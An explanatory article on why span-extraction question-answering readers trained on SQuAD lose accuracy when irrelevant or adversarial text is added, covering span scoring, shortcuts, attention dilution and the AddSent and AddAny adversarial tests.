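# Why question-answering models trained on short passages fail when irrelevant text is added

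## How span-extraction models are trained and scored

Extractive question answering means answering a question by selecting a span, a contiguous run of words, from a supplied text. In their survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) list it with three other reading tasks: filling in blanks, choosing from a list of answers, and composing an answer freely. Researchers call the model a reader and the text the context. Many readers are trained on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, whose contexts are single paragraphs from Wikipedia. They score well on such paragraphs but lose accuracy when irrelevant text is added to the context.

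In an invented example of this failure, a model is given the passage: "The lighthouse at Harnwick first shone in 1874. Ada Morrow, an engineer, designed it, and local masons built it from granite." When asked "Who designed the lighthouse at Harnwick?", the model returns "Ada Morrow". If someone adds the sentence "Thomas Vane designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery" to the end, the model may return "Thomas Vane" instead, even though the original text and the correct answer haven't changed.

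### From scores to a span

The plainest version of the machinery is the one that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, attached to their language encoder of that name. Question and paragraph go in as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a marker between them. For each token *i* the encoder produces a vector, $T_i$, which depends on all the other tokens in the sequence as well as on the token itself. The reader has two further vectors of its own, *S* for starts and *E* for ends. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is the start score of token *i*, and $E \cdot T_i$ is its end score. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, then turns the start scores into probabilities:

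$$P_{start}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The end scores go through a separate softmax. A span from *i* to *j* has the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the reader returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Most systems also cap the span's length. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) allowed the end to fall at most 15 tokens after the start. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2026), which used a reader of this design to find conflicting claims in company filings, allowed spans of up to 80 tokens.

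In a made-up scoring of the lighthouse example, "Ada" has a start score of 6, "1874" has 2, "masons" has 1, and the other words score too low to affect the result much. The softmax then gives "Ada" a probability of about 0.98. If the added sentence brings in "Thomas" with a score of 6.5, the probability of "Ada" falls to 0.37 and that of "Thomas" is 0.62. This example keeps the score of "Ada" fixed, but in a real encoder it might change, since each token's vector depends on the whole sequence. Added text can therefore do harm by bringing in a stronger candidate or by lowering the score of the original one.

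Training raises the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the correct start and end of the answer. In SQuAD 1.1, the paragraph always contains the answer. The start probabilities and the end probabilities each add up to one over the words of the context, so a model trained only this way returns a span even when the text contains no answer.

### Recurrent and pretrained readers

Before BERT, the standard reader was a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word. The usual example is BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. Its output stage is close to BERT's. It uses one softmax for the start and one for the end, and picks the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. Within one context, this ranks the spans exactly as adding the scores does. Unlike BERT, BiDAF takes only its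 word vectors ready-made, and these stay fixed. The layers above them, about 2.6 million parameters in all, learn from the question-answering data alone, in 12 passes over it.

Before fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues trained its encoder to fill in masked words in 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of Wikipedia. Fine-tuning adds only the vectors *S* and *E*, which in the smaller BERT contain 1,536 numbers, compared with 110 million existing parameters. It then adjusts all the parameters together for three passes over the training data. On the SQuAD development set, the smaller BERT reaches an F1 of 88.5, compared with 77.3 for a single BiDAF model (F1 measures word overlap and is defined below).

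BERT is pretrained on long stretches of text about many subjects before it is trained on SQuAD, while BiDAF is not. But when SQuAD is the only question-answering data, both models learn to identify where an answer starts and ends from SQuAD paragraphs alone. Pretraining might make a model more robust to added text, but it includes no examples of the question-answering task.

### Texts longer than the input limit

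BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, including the question, so it usually reads longer texts through a sliding window. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to build models that generalize to unfamiliar datasets. The baseline given to entrants moves a 512-token window along the text in steps of 128 tokens. For an 800-token text and an 11-token question, the question and three marker tokens leave room for 498 tokens of text in each window. The windows therefore start at tokens 1, 129, 257 and 385, and the last one reaches the end of the text. Token 450 appears in all four windows, each time with different surrounding text and therefore different scores. The overlap can give an answer near the edge of one window more context in the next. In an example from *Recurrent Chunking Mechanisms for Long-Text Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020),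 the answer is near the end of the first window, which includes little of the text after it. The next window starts 128 tokens later and includes more of that text.

Each window has its own softmax, so probabilities from different windows are on different scales. The MRQA baseline therefore returns the span with the highest raw score across all windows. Chen and colleagues did much the same with separate paragraphs.

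Training on long texts also requires a choice about what to do with windows that do not contain the answer. Fisch and colleagues dropped these windows, while *BERTVision* (2022) kept them and labelled them "no answer". This was possible because *BERTVision* used SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. If the trainer drops these windows, even a model trained on long documents gets no examples of text without an answer.

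Some systems have no sliding window and truncate long inputs. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured the effect of truncation in Laya, a classifier that chooses among listed options and does not extract spans. Its encoder was pretrained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, but the released model cuts off input at 512, and its answers don't indicate that text was dropped. When the decisive passage lay beyond the cutoff, accuracy was 26.4%, compared with 27.0% for guessing. Distraction can't explain such a loss because the evidence never reached the model, so any test that adds text has to rule out truncation first.

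### What SQuAD 1.1 contains

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and split them into 23,215 paragraphs, discarding any under 500 characters. Crowdworkers read each paragraph, wrote up to five questions on it and highlighted the answers in the text, producing 107,785 questions. They were urged to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. Even so, people who write a question while looking at the sentence that answers it will tend to reuse some of its vocabulary, or at least its way of dividing up the subject.

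SQuAD paragraphs are short. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0 average 120 words, questions 10 and answers 3. Fisch and colleagues got a similar average, 137 tokens, for the SQuAD data in their competition. Nearly every SQuAD paragraph therefore fits easily into a single window under BERT's limit.

The dataset covers a broad range of subjects, from musical celebrities to abstract concepts, but every context is a single short paragraph that covers one topic and contains the answer. Chen and colleagues objected early on that datasets of this kind assume somebody has already found the relevant passage, which is unrealistic for a system that has to search for it. The mismatch persists in current uses of extraction. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) is a system that answers research questions with word-for-word quotations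 from retrieved papers. Its test set pairs 100 queries with retrieved passages, and annotators found nothing relevant in 53 of the pairs.

SQuAD gives a model some practice in ignoring irrelevant text, since most sentences in a typical paragraph do not answer the question and training lowers the scores of their words. But this may not take much skill. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a logistic regression relying largely on word matches and grammatical patterns picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and they concluded that most of the difficulty lay in finding the exact span within it. A paragraph about one lighthouse rarely mentions a second designer, so a model can do well by looking for a person's name near the word "designed". That method gives it no way to reject a second designer, such as Thomas Vane, when one is added.

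### Exact match and F1

The two standard measures both come from the original SQuAD paper and ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predicted answers identical to a gold answer, meaning one an annotator marked as correct. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It treats the predicted and gold answers as bags of words and is calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the predicted words that are in the gold answer and R (recall) is the share of the gold words that are in the prediction.

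Suppose the gold answer is "Ada Morrow" and the model returns "the engineer Ada Morrow". Scoring ignores the article, so two of the three remaining words are correct and precision is 2/3. Recall is 1 because the answer includes both gold words. This gives an F1 of 0.8, but exact match (EM) is 0. If the model had returned "Thomas Vane", both F1 and EM would be 0. On a test consisting of those two answers and one perfect answer, the model would score 33.3 EM and 60.0 F1. When a question has several gold answers, the model's answer is compared with each and receives the highest score.

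The best models had matched human scores on these measures by the end of 2018. Devlin and colleagues reported that a single large BERT model, with some extra training on another dataset, scored 85.1 EM and 91.8 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, compared with 82.3 and 91.2 for humans.

When a model picks a distractor in the added text instead of the right answer, it usually loses the whole point for that question, whereas a badly trimmed span loses only a fraction. A large fall in F1 therefore suggests that the model is choosing wrong answers rather than misplacing the boundaries of right ones. The scorer compares strings and does not check where in the context a span came from. If an added paragraph happens to contain the words "Ada Morrow", a model that takes them from there still gets full marks, and the test understates how much the added text misled it.

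### Kinds of distractor

A distractor is any text in the context that does not answer the question. Researchers have used three main kinds, and the lighthouse paragraph could receive any of them:

| Kind | Added sentence | What it shares with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "Most lichens grow less than a centimetre a year." | Nothing |
| Same topic | "Harnwick's harbour closed to large ships in 1931." | The place |
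| Adversarial | "Thomas Vane designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery." | The wording of the question, and a person's name |

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, set the pattern for adversarial distractor sentences. They changed key words in the question, chose a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. The statement has to resemble an answer without contradicting the true one. Otherwise the question would have two answers, and it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for choosing the false one.

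The kinds of irrelevant text overlap. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), a study of irrelevant passages in systems that retrieve text before answering, uses the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born and classes a sentence giving his son Robert's birth date as merely a "related topic". Because that sentence mentions a birth, a date and someone named Lincoln, it would count as adversarial elsewhere. The content of the added text is therefore a safer guide than its label.

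Adding tokens is different from adding plausible wrong answers, although a single paragraph often does both. Under Chen and colleagues' length cap, a context of 137 tokens has 2,072 legal spans and one of 800 tokens has 12,680, so length alone creates more possible wrong answers, though most are unlikely to be chosen. Adding 1,000 tokens, each with a start score of 0, to the lighthouse example lowers the probability of "Ada" from 0.98 to 0.29, but "Ada" remains the answer because no other word comes near it. The single word "Thomas", with a start score of 6.5, was enough to change the answer. If real models fail on long neutral text, it must be because some of the new words score higher than they should or because the added text changes the scores of the old ones.

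Two recent test designs for general-purpose language models separate the effects of length and similarity by holding length fixed. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled contexts of a set size with a mixture of on-topic passages and either random Wikipedia passages or repeated filler text, and varied only the proportions. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) surrounded a source document with two or four others, either on its topic or drawn at random, and matched the two groups in length. They built the benchmark because they thought earlier work tended to mix up the two effects.

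The position of the evidence can also vary independently of document length. For their main measurement, Khan and T kept every document at about 1,800 tokens and moved the evidence within it. The released classifier was right 60.5% of the time when the decisive passage came first and 38.4% when 100 tokens of office boilerplate preceded it. Their documents were synthetic and their model does not extract spans, so the size of the drop may not carry over to span-extraction models. Still, position affected accuracy while length stayed about the same, so a test that adds text before the answer does not measure the effect of length alone.

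A SQuAD reader may fail on a lengthened context because of the length itself, the presence of plausible wrong answers, the new position of the right answer, or the lack of training on text without an answer. More than one of these causes can apply at once. For example, a wrong answer like Thomas Vane may score highest because training never penalised a high score in a passage that held no answer. An experimenter can vary length, wrong answers and position at test time with a trained reader, but measuring the effect of the missing training examples requires training a second reader that includes them.

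## What training on answer-bearing passages leaves undetermined

Every passage in SQuAD 1.1 contains the answer to its question. Training on these passages teaches a model to score the gold span above the other spans in the same paragraph. It does not determine how high the model should score spans in a paragraph without an answer, or whether the model should check that a span answers the question before returning it. Two models can therefore do equally well on SQuAD but behave quite differently when irrelevant text is added.

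### Scores from separate paragraphs

Adding the same constant *c* to every score in a paragraph leaves the softmax unchanged, because the constant cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{s_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The training loss depends on the scores only through the probabilities, so adding 100 to every score in a paragraph doesn't change the loss. This property is called shift invariance. The gradient of the loss with respect to a candidate's score is that candidate's probability, minus one if the candidate is the gold answer. These gradients sum to zero over a paragraph, so they never push all the scores up or down together.

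That does no harm while the reader works on a single paragraph. It matters when a system reads several paragraphs or windows separately and returns the span with the highest raw score, as the MRQA baseline does. Suppose there are three paragraphs, each with two candidate spans worth considering:

| Paragraph | Contains the answer | Scores of its two candidates | Probability of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
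| A | Yes | 5 and 2 | 0.95 |
| B | No | 9 and 8 | 0.73 |
| C | No | 4 and −2 | 0.998 |

Choosing the span with the highest raw score gives a wrong answer from paragraph B. Choosing by probability ranks A's best span above B's, but ranks C's above both. C's best span has a lower raw score than A's, and its probability is higher only because the next-best span in C scores so low. Each probability measures how well a span scores relative to the others in its own paragraph, so a wrong span can have a high probability if the others score much lower.

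Clark and Gardner made this argument in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017). They proposed shared normalisation, a training objective that uses one softmax over all the paragraphs. Under this objective, A's best span would get a probability of only 0.01, and training would have to correct the scores in B.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) also provides evidence that a SQuAD reader's probabilities are unreliable on unfamiliar text. Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a BERT reader on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and another dataset, letting it decline to answer whenever its top probability fell below a threshold. To keep 80% of its answers correct, it could answer only 48% of the questions. A perfect ranking of the same answers, from most to least reliable, would have allowed 75%. Every context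 in this test contained an answer, so the result doesn't show what happens when the answer is missing.

Shift invariance means that training allows scores to be incomparable across paragraphs, but it doesn't prove that readers produce such scores. The same encoder and the same vectors *S* and *E* score every paragraph, so the scores may end up on roughly the same scale anyway. The argument also doesn't apply when the added text is in the same context as the answer. If someone appends the sentence about Thomas Vane to the Harnwick paragraph, one softmax covers both names and their scores are directly comparable, so a failure there needs another explanation.

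### Rules that work when an answer is always present

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued in *Know What You Don't Know* that if every paragraph is sure to contain the answer, a model only has to pick the span that seems most related to the question and never has to check that the text supports that span. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) had already noted that SQuAD models assume an answer exists because every SQuAD question has one.

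One reader could rank spans by how related they look to the question, and another could do the same but also reject spans the text does not support. If the top-ranked span is always correct, the second reader never rejects it, so both readers have the same loss and training does not favor the second. In practice the top-ranked span is sometimes wrong, and checking for support would help on those questions. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many SQuAD questions simple rules can answer.

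*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) suggests that simple cues are enough to answer many questions. It describes a rule with two parts. The answer should be the kind of thing the question asks for, such as a time for "when" or a person for "who" (type matching), and the words around the answer should also appear in the question (lexical overlap). One of the paper's examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The paragraph lists two palaces and the church, each followed by dates in brackets, so a reader can pick the dates next to the church's name without working out what they refer to.

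Weissenborn and colleagues built a recurrent reader called FastQA around these two ideas. Where other readers used elaborate layers to compare the question with the context, FastQA attaches two extra numbers to each context word. One of them is 1 if the word appears in the question and 0 if it doesn't. Adding just that number to a plain recurrent network raised F1 on the SQuAD development set from 58.2 to 71.8. The full FastQA model reached 77.1 on the test set, close to BiDAF's 77.3.

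They also inspected a sample of FastQA's answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for about 35 of 55 mistakes. The mistakes are better evidence that FastQA follows the rule, since any competent reader will give the same answer as a good rule when the rule is right. In one mistake, FastQA was asked which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism, and it answered "Tibetan", from a mention of Tibetan Buddhism, instead of Taoism.

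*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) calls such rules shortcuts, meaning statistical regularities that let a model score well without learning everything the task was meant to require. One example is a SQuAD question about what a geologist has to find to tell a normal fault from a thrust fault. The question begins "Finding what helps", and the paragraph has a sentence that begins "Finding the key bed" and continues in almost the same words. The survey also describes work in which BiDAF could infer answers from only the first few words of a question by matching the type of entity, and other work on models that use the position of the answer in the passage as a shortcut.

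If readers rely on type matching and lexical overlap, a distractor should do more harm the better it matches the question's expected answer type and wording. Of the three sentences added to the lighthouse paragraph, only the one about Thomas Vane matches both, so it should do the most harm.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found support for the part about wording. They estimated how much each question word contributed to a model's answer. Misleading sentences of the kind Jia and Liang wrote were 50% more likely to fool the model when they included the question nouns that had contributed most.

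The same reasoning suggests that adding irrelevant passages to the training data may not help if they are too easy to reject. A model can reject a sentence about lichens using the rules it already has. This is why Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang wanted each unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type.

An early attempt to teach FastQA to abstain shows that adding a no-answer option doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Talker Ensemble* (2018) describes a chatbot that used FastQA, which often gave nonsensical answers when the text was off topic. Its developers paired SQuAD questions with other Wikipedia paragraphs and added a special token that the model could select when there was no answer. The retrained model rejected 87% of the off-topic paragraphs, but its F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions fell to 58.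 Some of the added paragraphs contained the answer, which may have interfered with training. But the drop would also be expected if the cues FastQA uses to find an answer are poor indicators of whether one exists.

Most of these results come from recurrent readers, and FastQA has the word-matching cue built in. A pretrained reader may have learned a better method. Many SQuAD paragraphs mention several people or dates, so training penalises a reader that relies on type matching alone. A high score on SQuAD is compatible with using shortcuts but doesn't prove that a particular reader uses them.

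### More text, more rivals

A reader that is rarely wrong with one added paragraph can still be wrong often when many are added. Suppose each added paragraph has an independent 5% chance of containing a span that outscores the gold span. The gold span then still scores highest after *k* added paragraphs with probability $0.95^k$, which is 95% for one paragraph and 49% for fourteen.

It is unrealistic to treat the risks from added paragraphs as independent, because paragraphs from the same article share names, dates and vocabulary, and all compete with the same gold score. The lower that score is, the more of them can cause a failure. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one question in ten has a 50% chance of failing with each added paragraph and the other nine never fail. The average risk per paragraph is still 5%, but after fourteen paragraphs the model gets 90% of the questions right, so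 the 49% calculated from equal, independent risks is pessimistic. Almost all the loss in accuracy comes from the first few paragraphs.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turned this kind of calculation into a theorem about the scores a language model uses to pick out relevant parts of its input. They assume that the score of the relevant item has a ceiling and that the scores of *N* distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution. Accuracy then cannot exceed

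$$a_0 + (1-a_0)\,q^N$$

where *q* is the chance that a single distractor stays too low to take over, and $a_0$ is a cap on accuracy when the relevant item gets too little weight. As *N* grows, the second term shrinks to zero. To prevent this, the relevant item's lead over the average distractor has to grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$.

The lead that the gold span needs grows slowly with the number of rivals. If rival scores follow a normal distribution, a 5% risk that a rival from one paragraph outscores the gold span means that the gold span scores 1.64 standard deviations above the average rival. Keeping the total risk at 5% requires a lead of 2.68 standard deviations against fourteen rivals and 3.97 against 1,400. But training on single short paragraphs does little to increase the lead beyond what those paragraphs require, because the loss is close to zero once the gold span's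 probability is close to one.

Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that real scores are correlated, and their test didn't produce a steady decline. They hid a fact among sentences from a novel, along with several decoys phrased the same way, and asked GPT-4o to retrieve it. The model was right in all ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Ten trials per length are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but levelling off would make sense if only some of the facts were easy to confuse with the decoys.

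### Dilution

As in the lighthouse example, neutral text lowers the probability of the top candidate, but that candidate still ranks first. If the gold candidate has a score of 8 and *n* other tokens each have a score of 0, the gold candidate's probability is $e^8/(e^8+n)$. This is 0.95 for *n* = 150, 0.50 for *n* = 3,000 and 0.09 for *n* = 30,000. This dilution in the output softmax can still cause errors in a larger system, for instance one that ignores answers below a fixed probability or compares probabilities between long and short paragraphs.

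Dilution inside the encoder can change the answer itself. BERT uses attention to build each token's vector. It scores every token in the sequence for relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average. Suppose the vector for "Ada" depends on a high attention score of 8 for the word "designed", and all other tokens score 0. In a context of 150 other tokens, "designed" supplies 95% of the average. With 3,000, it supplies half, and filler supplies the rest. This changes the vector for "Ada" and therefore its start score, which may drop below another word's. BiDAF similarly averages the whole context into one vector using softmax weights.

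In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved that attention must eventually flatten out in this way. If the highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most δ, no token's weight can be greater than $e^{\delta}/n$, which goes to zero as the number of tokens, $n$, grows. They showed that the scores in a standard transformer do stay within a fixed range, because its vocabulary is finite. They also showed that flattening eventually forces mistakes. For example, if a model has to find the largest item in a list of one large item and many copies of a smaller one, adding enough copies makes the large item's weight too small for the computer to represent accurately. The model then can't distinguish the list from one without the large item.

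One experiment trained a single attention layer to report the class of the largest item in a list, out of ten possible classes. The training lists had up to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

The theorem is about very long inputs and is less informative about inputs of a few hundred tokens. In Gemma 2B, a small language model, Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in each attention head, a unit that computes its own set of weights. The gap averaged 5.7 across heads, and the largest was 14.8. A head with a gap of 5.7 can put at most 69% of its attention on one token in a 137-token paragraph and at most 37% in a 512-token window. A head with a gap of 14.8 can put nearly all its attention on one token at either length. BERT's windows stop at 512 tokens,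 so further paragraphs add more windows and more competing candidate answers but don't dilute attention any more.

How much the added text dilutes attention also depends on what it contains. One simple model, in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), makes attention to the answer proportional to its share of the text, which amounts to giving every token the same score. Gao and colleagues derived a formula that allows for different scores. Leaving out the question and instructions, the share of attention on the relevant passage is

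$$\frac{1}{1 + T\left[(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,e^{-\Delta_h}\right]}$$

Here *T* is the number of distractor tokens, and *p* is the proportion that are hard, meaning that they closely resemble the relevant passage. Hard distractors score $\Delta_h$ below the relevant passage, and the rest, which are easy, score $\Delta_e$ below it. With 1,000 distractor tokens and invented gaps of 4 for the hard ones and 8 for the easy ones, the relevant passage gets 75% of the attention when all the distractors are easy, 32% when a tenth are hard, and 5% when all are hard. Most of this drop comes from replacing the first tenth, although the length stays the same.

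Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured attention in five small language models that had to look up a code number in a longer text. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When statements in the same format as the relevant one replaced the filler, its accuracy fell to 11% to 21% in contexts of 8,000 tokens or more. In shorter contexts, across all five models, the share of attention left on the relevant statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so the link between attention and loss is a correlation.

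Most of the accuracy loss in Liu's test came from statements that gave a different code for the same name. Those contexts contain two conflicting answers, which Jia and Liang designed their distractors to avoid. When the competing statements were only about other names, as with Thomas Vane's lighthouse, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. Ghaffari and colleagues, however, found that records of that kind lowered accuracy. With 300 records in every test, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 100% of the time when the other records were unrelated filler and 89% when they had the same format but described other entities.

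Several recent methods counteract dilution by multiplying attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) uses the factor $s \log n$, where *n* is the input length and *s* is learned. A token whose score exceeds all others by more than 1/*s* then keeps its attention however long the input is. With *s* at 0.168, the starting value Nakanishi used to convert existing models, a token with a score of 8 among others at 0 would get about 85% of the attention in a 150-token context and 97% in a 30,000-token one. In the paper's experiments, a model trained on 1,024 tokens could retrieve planted facts reasonably well from texts up to ten times as long.

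Some theory supports the choice of a logarithm. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved for a simplified model that a smaller factor leaves attention spread almost evenly, while a larger one makes each token attend only to itself. However, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) found that Nakanishi's scaling method worked well for copying long sequences but poorly on more complex tasks, where a method that could give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero did better.

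Scaling also doesn't change which token has the highest score. If the phrase "lighthouse at Port Ellery" scores higher than "lighthouse at Harnwick", multiplying both scores by the same factor widens the gap. Veličković and colleagues considered making trained models attend only to the top-scoring item, but on long inputs that item may be the wrong one. They instead tried a milder form of sharpening, which raised accuracy on inputs of 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%.

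## Tests that add one misleading sentence

If a model chooses answers by type and wording, one well-chosen sentence should mislead it. Jia and Liang tested this on 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph without changing the question or the correct answer. A sentence in the middle could have separated a pronoun from the noun it refers to, and one at the start would have displaced the topic sentence.

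### How AddSent writes a sentence

The main procedure, AddSent, first alters the question so that a statement built from it will be about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a set of word vectors, where words with similar uses lie close together. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, AddSent leaves the paragraph as it was.

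Next, Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. If the true answer is a person, for example, the fake answer is always "Jeff Dean". In the ABC example, the true answer is a proper noun that their software did not recognise as a particular kind of name, so the fake answer is "Central Park". About 50 hand-written rules then turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

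Sentences made this way are often clumsy, so five crowdworkers each write a corrected version of every sentence. Three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer. AddSent then tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

According to one test paragraph, from an article on Super Bowl 50, Peyton Manning was the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl, at 39, and John Elway held the previous record, at 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. An ensemble of BiDAF readers (several trained copies whose predictions are combined) answers "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." is added to the paragraph, the ensemble answers "Jeff Dean", although the sentence names a different event and doesn't mention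 anyone's age.

### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddSent queries the model to find the approved sentence that most harms its answers. AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random, without querying the model, and adds the same one for every model tested.

AddAny adds a string of ten words that need not be grammatical. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the F1 score expected from the model's probabilities. It makes up to six passes, adding four new starting strings after the third, and stops as soon as the model's answer shares no word with the correct one. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words, using only the 1,000 most frequent words in a standard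 collection of English texts.

Jia and Liang developed these procedures on two similar recurrent models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, using single and ensemble versions of each. They then ran the two sentence-based tests on twelve more published models.

| Added text | How the text is chosen | Average F1, four readers | Average F1, sixteen readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| AddOneSent | At random from the approved sentences | 43.4 | 46.6 |
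| AddSent | Worst of up to five approved sentences | 31.3 | 36.4 |
| AddCommon | Search over common words | 46.1 | |
| AddAny | Search over common and question words | 6.7 | |

Every reader scored much lower with the added sentence. The best under AddSent, the single-model Mnemonic Reader, scored 46.6, and even the logistic regression from the original SQuAD paper fell from 50.4 to 23.2. Later, pretrained readers lost less. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports F1 scores under AddSent of 54.0 for a BERT reader and 72.3 for a larger RoBERTa reader. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, still found large drops under AddOneSent for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT.

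The averages understate the harm because they include questions for which the procedure produced no usable sentence. Majumder, Samant and Durrett counted 787 altered questions out of the 1,000 in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering* (2021). If the other 213 were as easy as the average question, the sixteen models scored about 26 on the altered ones.

People did much better on the same material. Jia and Liang showed each paragraph to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. However, the AddSent score uses the worst result from up to five versions, and people who answer a question five times will sometimes make mistakes for unrelated reasons. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence.

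For the four main readers, the figure was 96.6%, counting only questions that the reader had answered exactly right before the sentence was added. BiDAF scores the start and end of an answer separately, so in a few of its errors only the end moved into the added sentence, and the answer ran across much of the paragraph. In 5.0% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the answer was longer than 29 words, the length of the longest gold answer in the development set.

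Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one in which the added sentence contradicted the true answer. The contradiction arose because the procedure had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

### How little length has to do with it

The Jeff Dean sentence has 11 words and a SQuAD paragraph has about 120, so the dilution is negligible. For a gold candidate with a score of 8, ten more neutral tokens lower the probability from 0.956 to 0.953. The sentence goes at the end, so the true answer keeps its position. The context still contains the answer, so the reader never has to abstain. AddSent and AddOneSent therefore measure how easily a reader confuses the answer with a plausible wrong one, and they give almost no information about the effect of length.

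AddCommon is a partial exception. It lowers the four models' scores by about 30 points, although its ten words don't form a statement and come from a list that doesn't depend on the question. But the search can try thousands of strings on each question before choosing one, so this result shows that a harmful string of common words exists for many questions. Jia and Liang did not measure the effect of ten common words picked at random, which could be far smaller.

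Text chosen to fool one model does not always fool another. The strings that AddAny found for the single BiDAF model reduced that model's F1 to 4.8, but the single Match-LSTM model scored 58.4 on the same strings. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Those chosen against BiDAF reduced Match-LSTM's F1 to 32.7, lower than its 39.0 on randomly chosen sentences. Much of AddAny's success therefore depends on quirks of one trained model, while AddSent exploits a weakness that the models share.

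### Which questions survive

The BiDAF ensemble was harder to mislead on questions that were short or shared a phrase with the original paragraph. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% had four consecutive words in common with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes but only 11.8% of the failures.

Both patterns make sense if the model looks for the sentence that best matches the question. When the paragraph repeats a run of words from the question, the sentence containing the answer matches very well, and AddSent may change one of those words in the sentence it adds, which breaks the run. If the question is short, one changed word can remove most of the added sentence's resemblance to it, but a long question still has many other words to match.

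The model's matching of questions to text can be crude. When asked "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the model answered "corruption", which it took from the added sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption", even though that sentence describes no method.

Mudrakarta and colleagues estimated how much each question word contributes to the answers of QANet, a model that combines convolution with self-attention. They used integrated gradients, a technique that moves gradually from an empty question to the real one and measures how strongly the answer's probability responds to each word along the way. Adding up a word's responses gives its contribution, and the contributions of all the words sum to the total change in probability.

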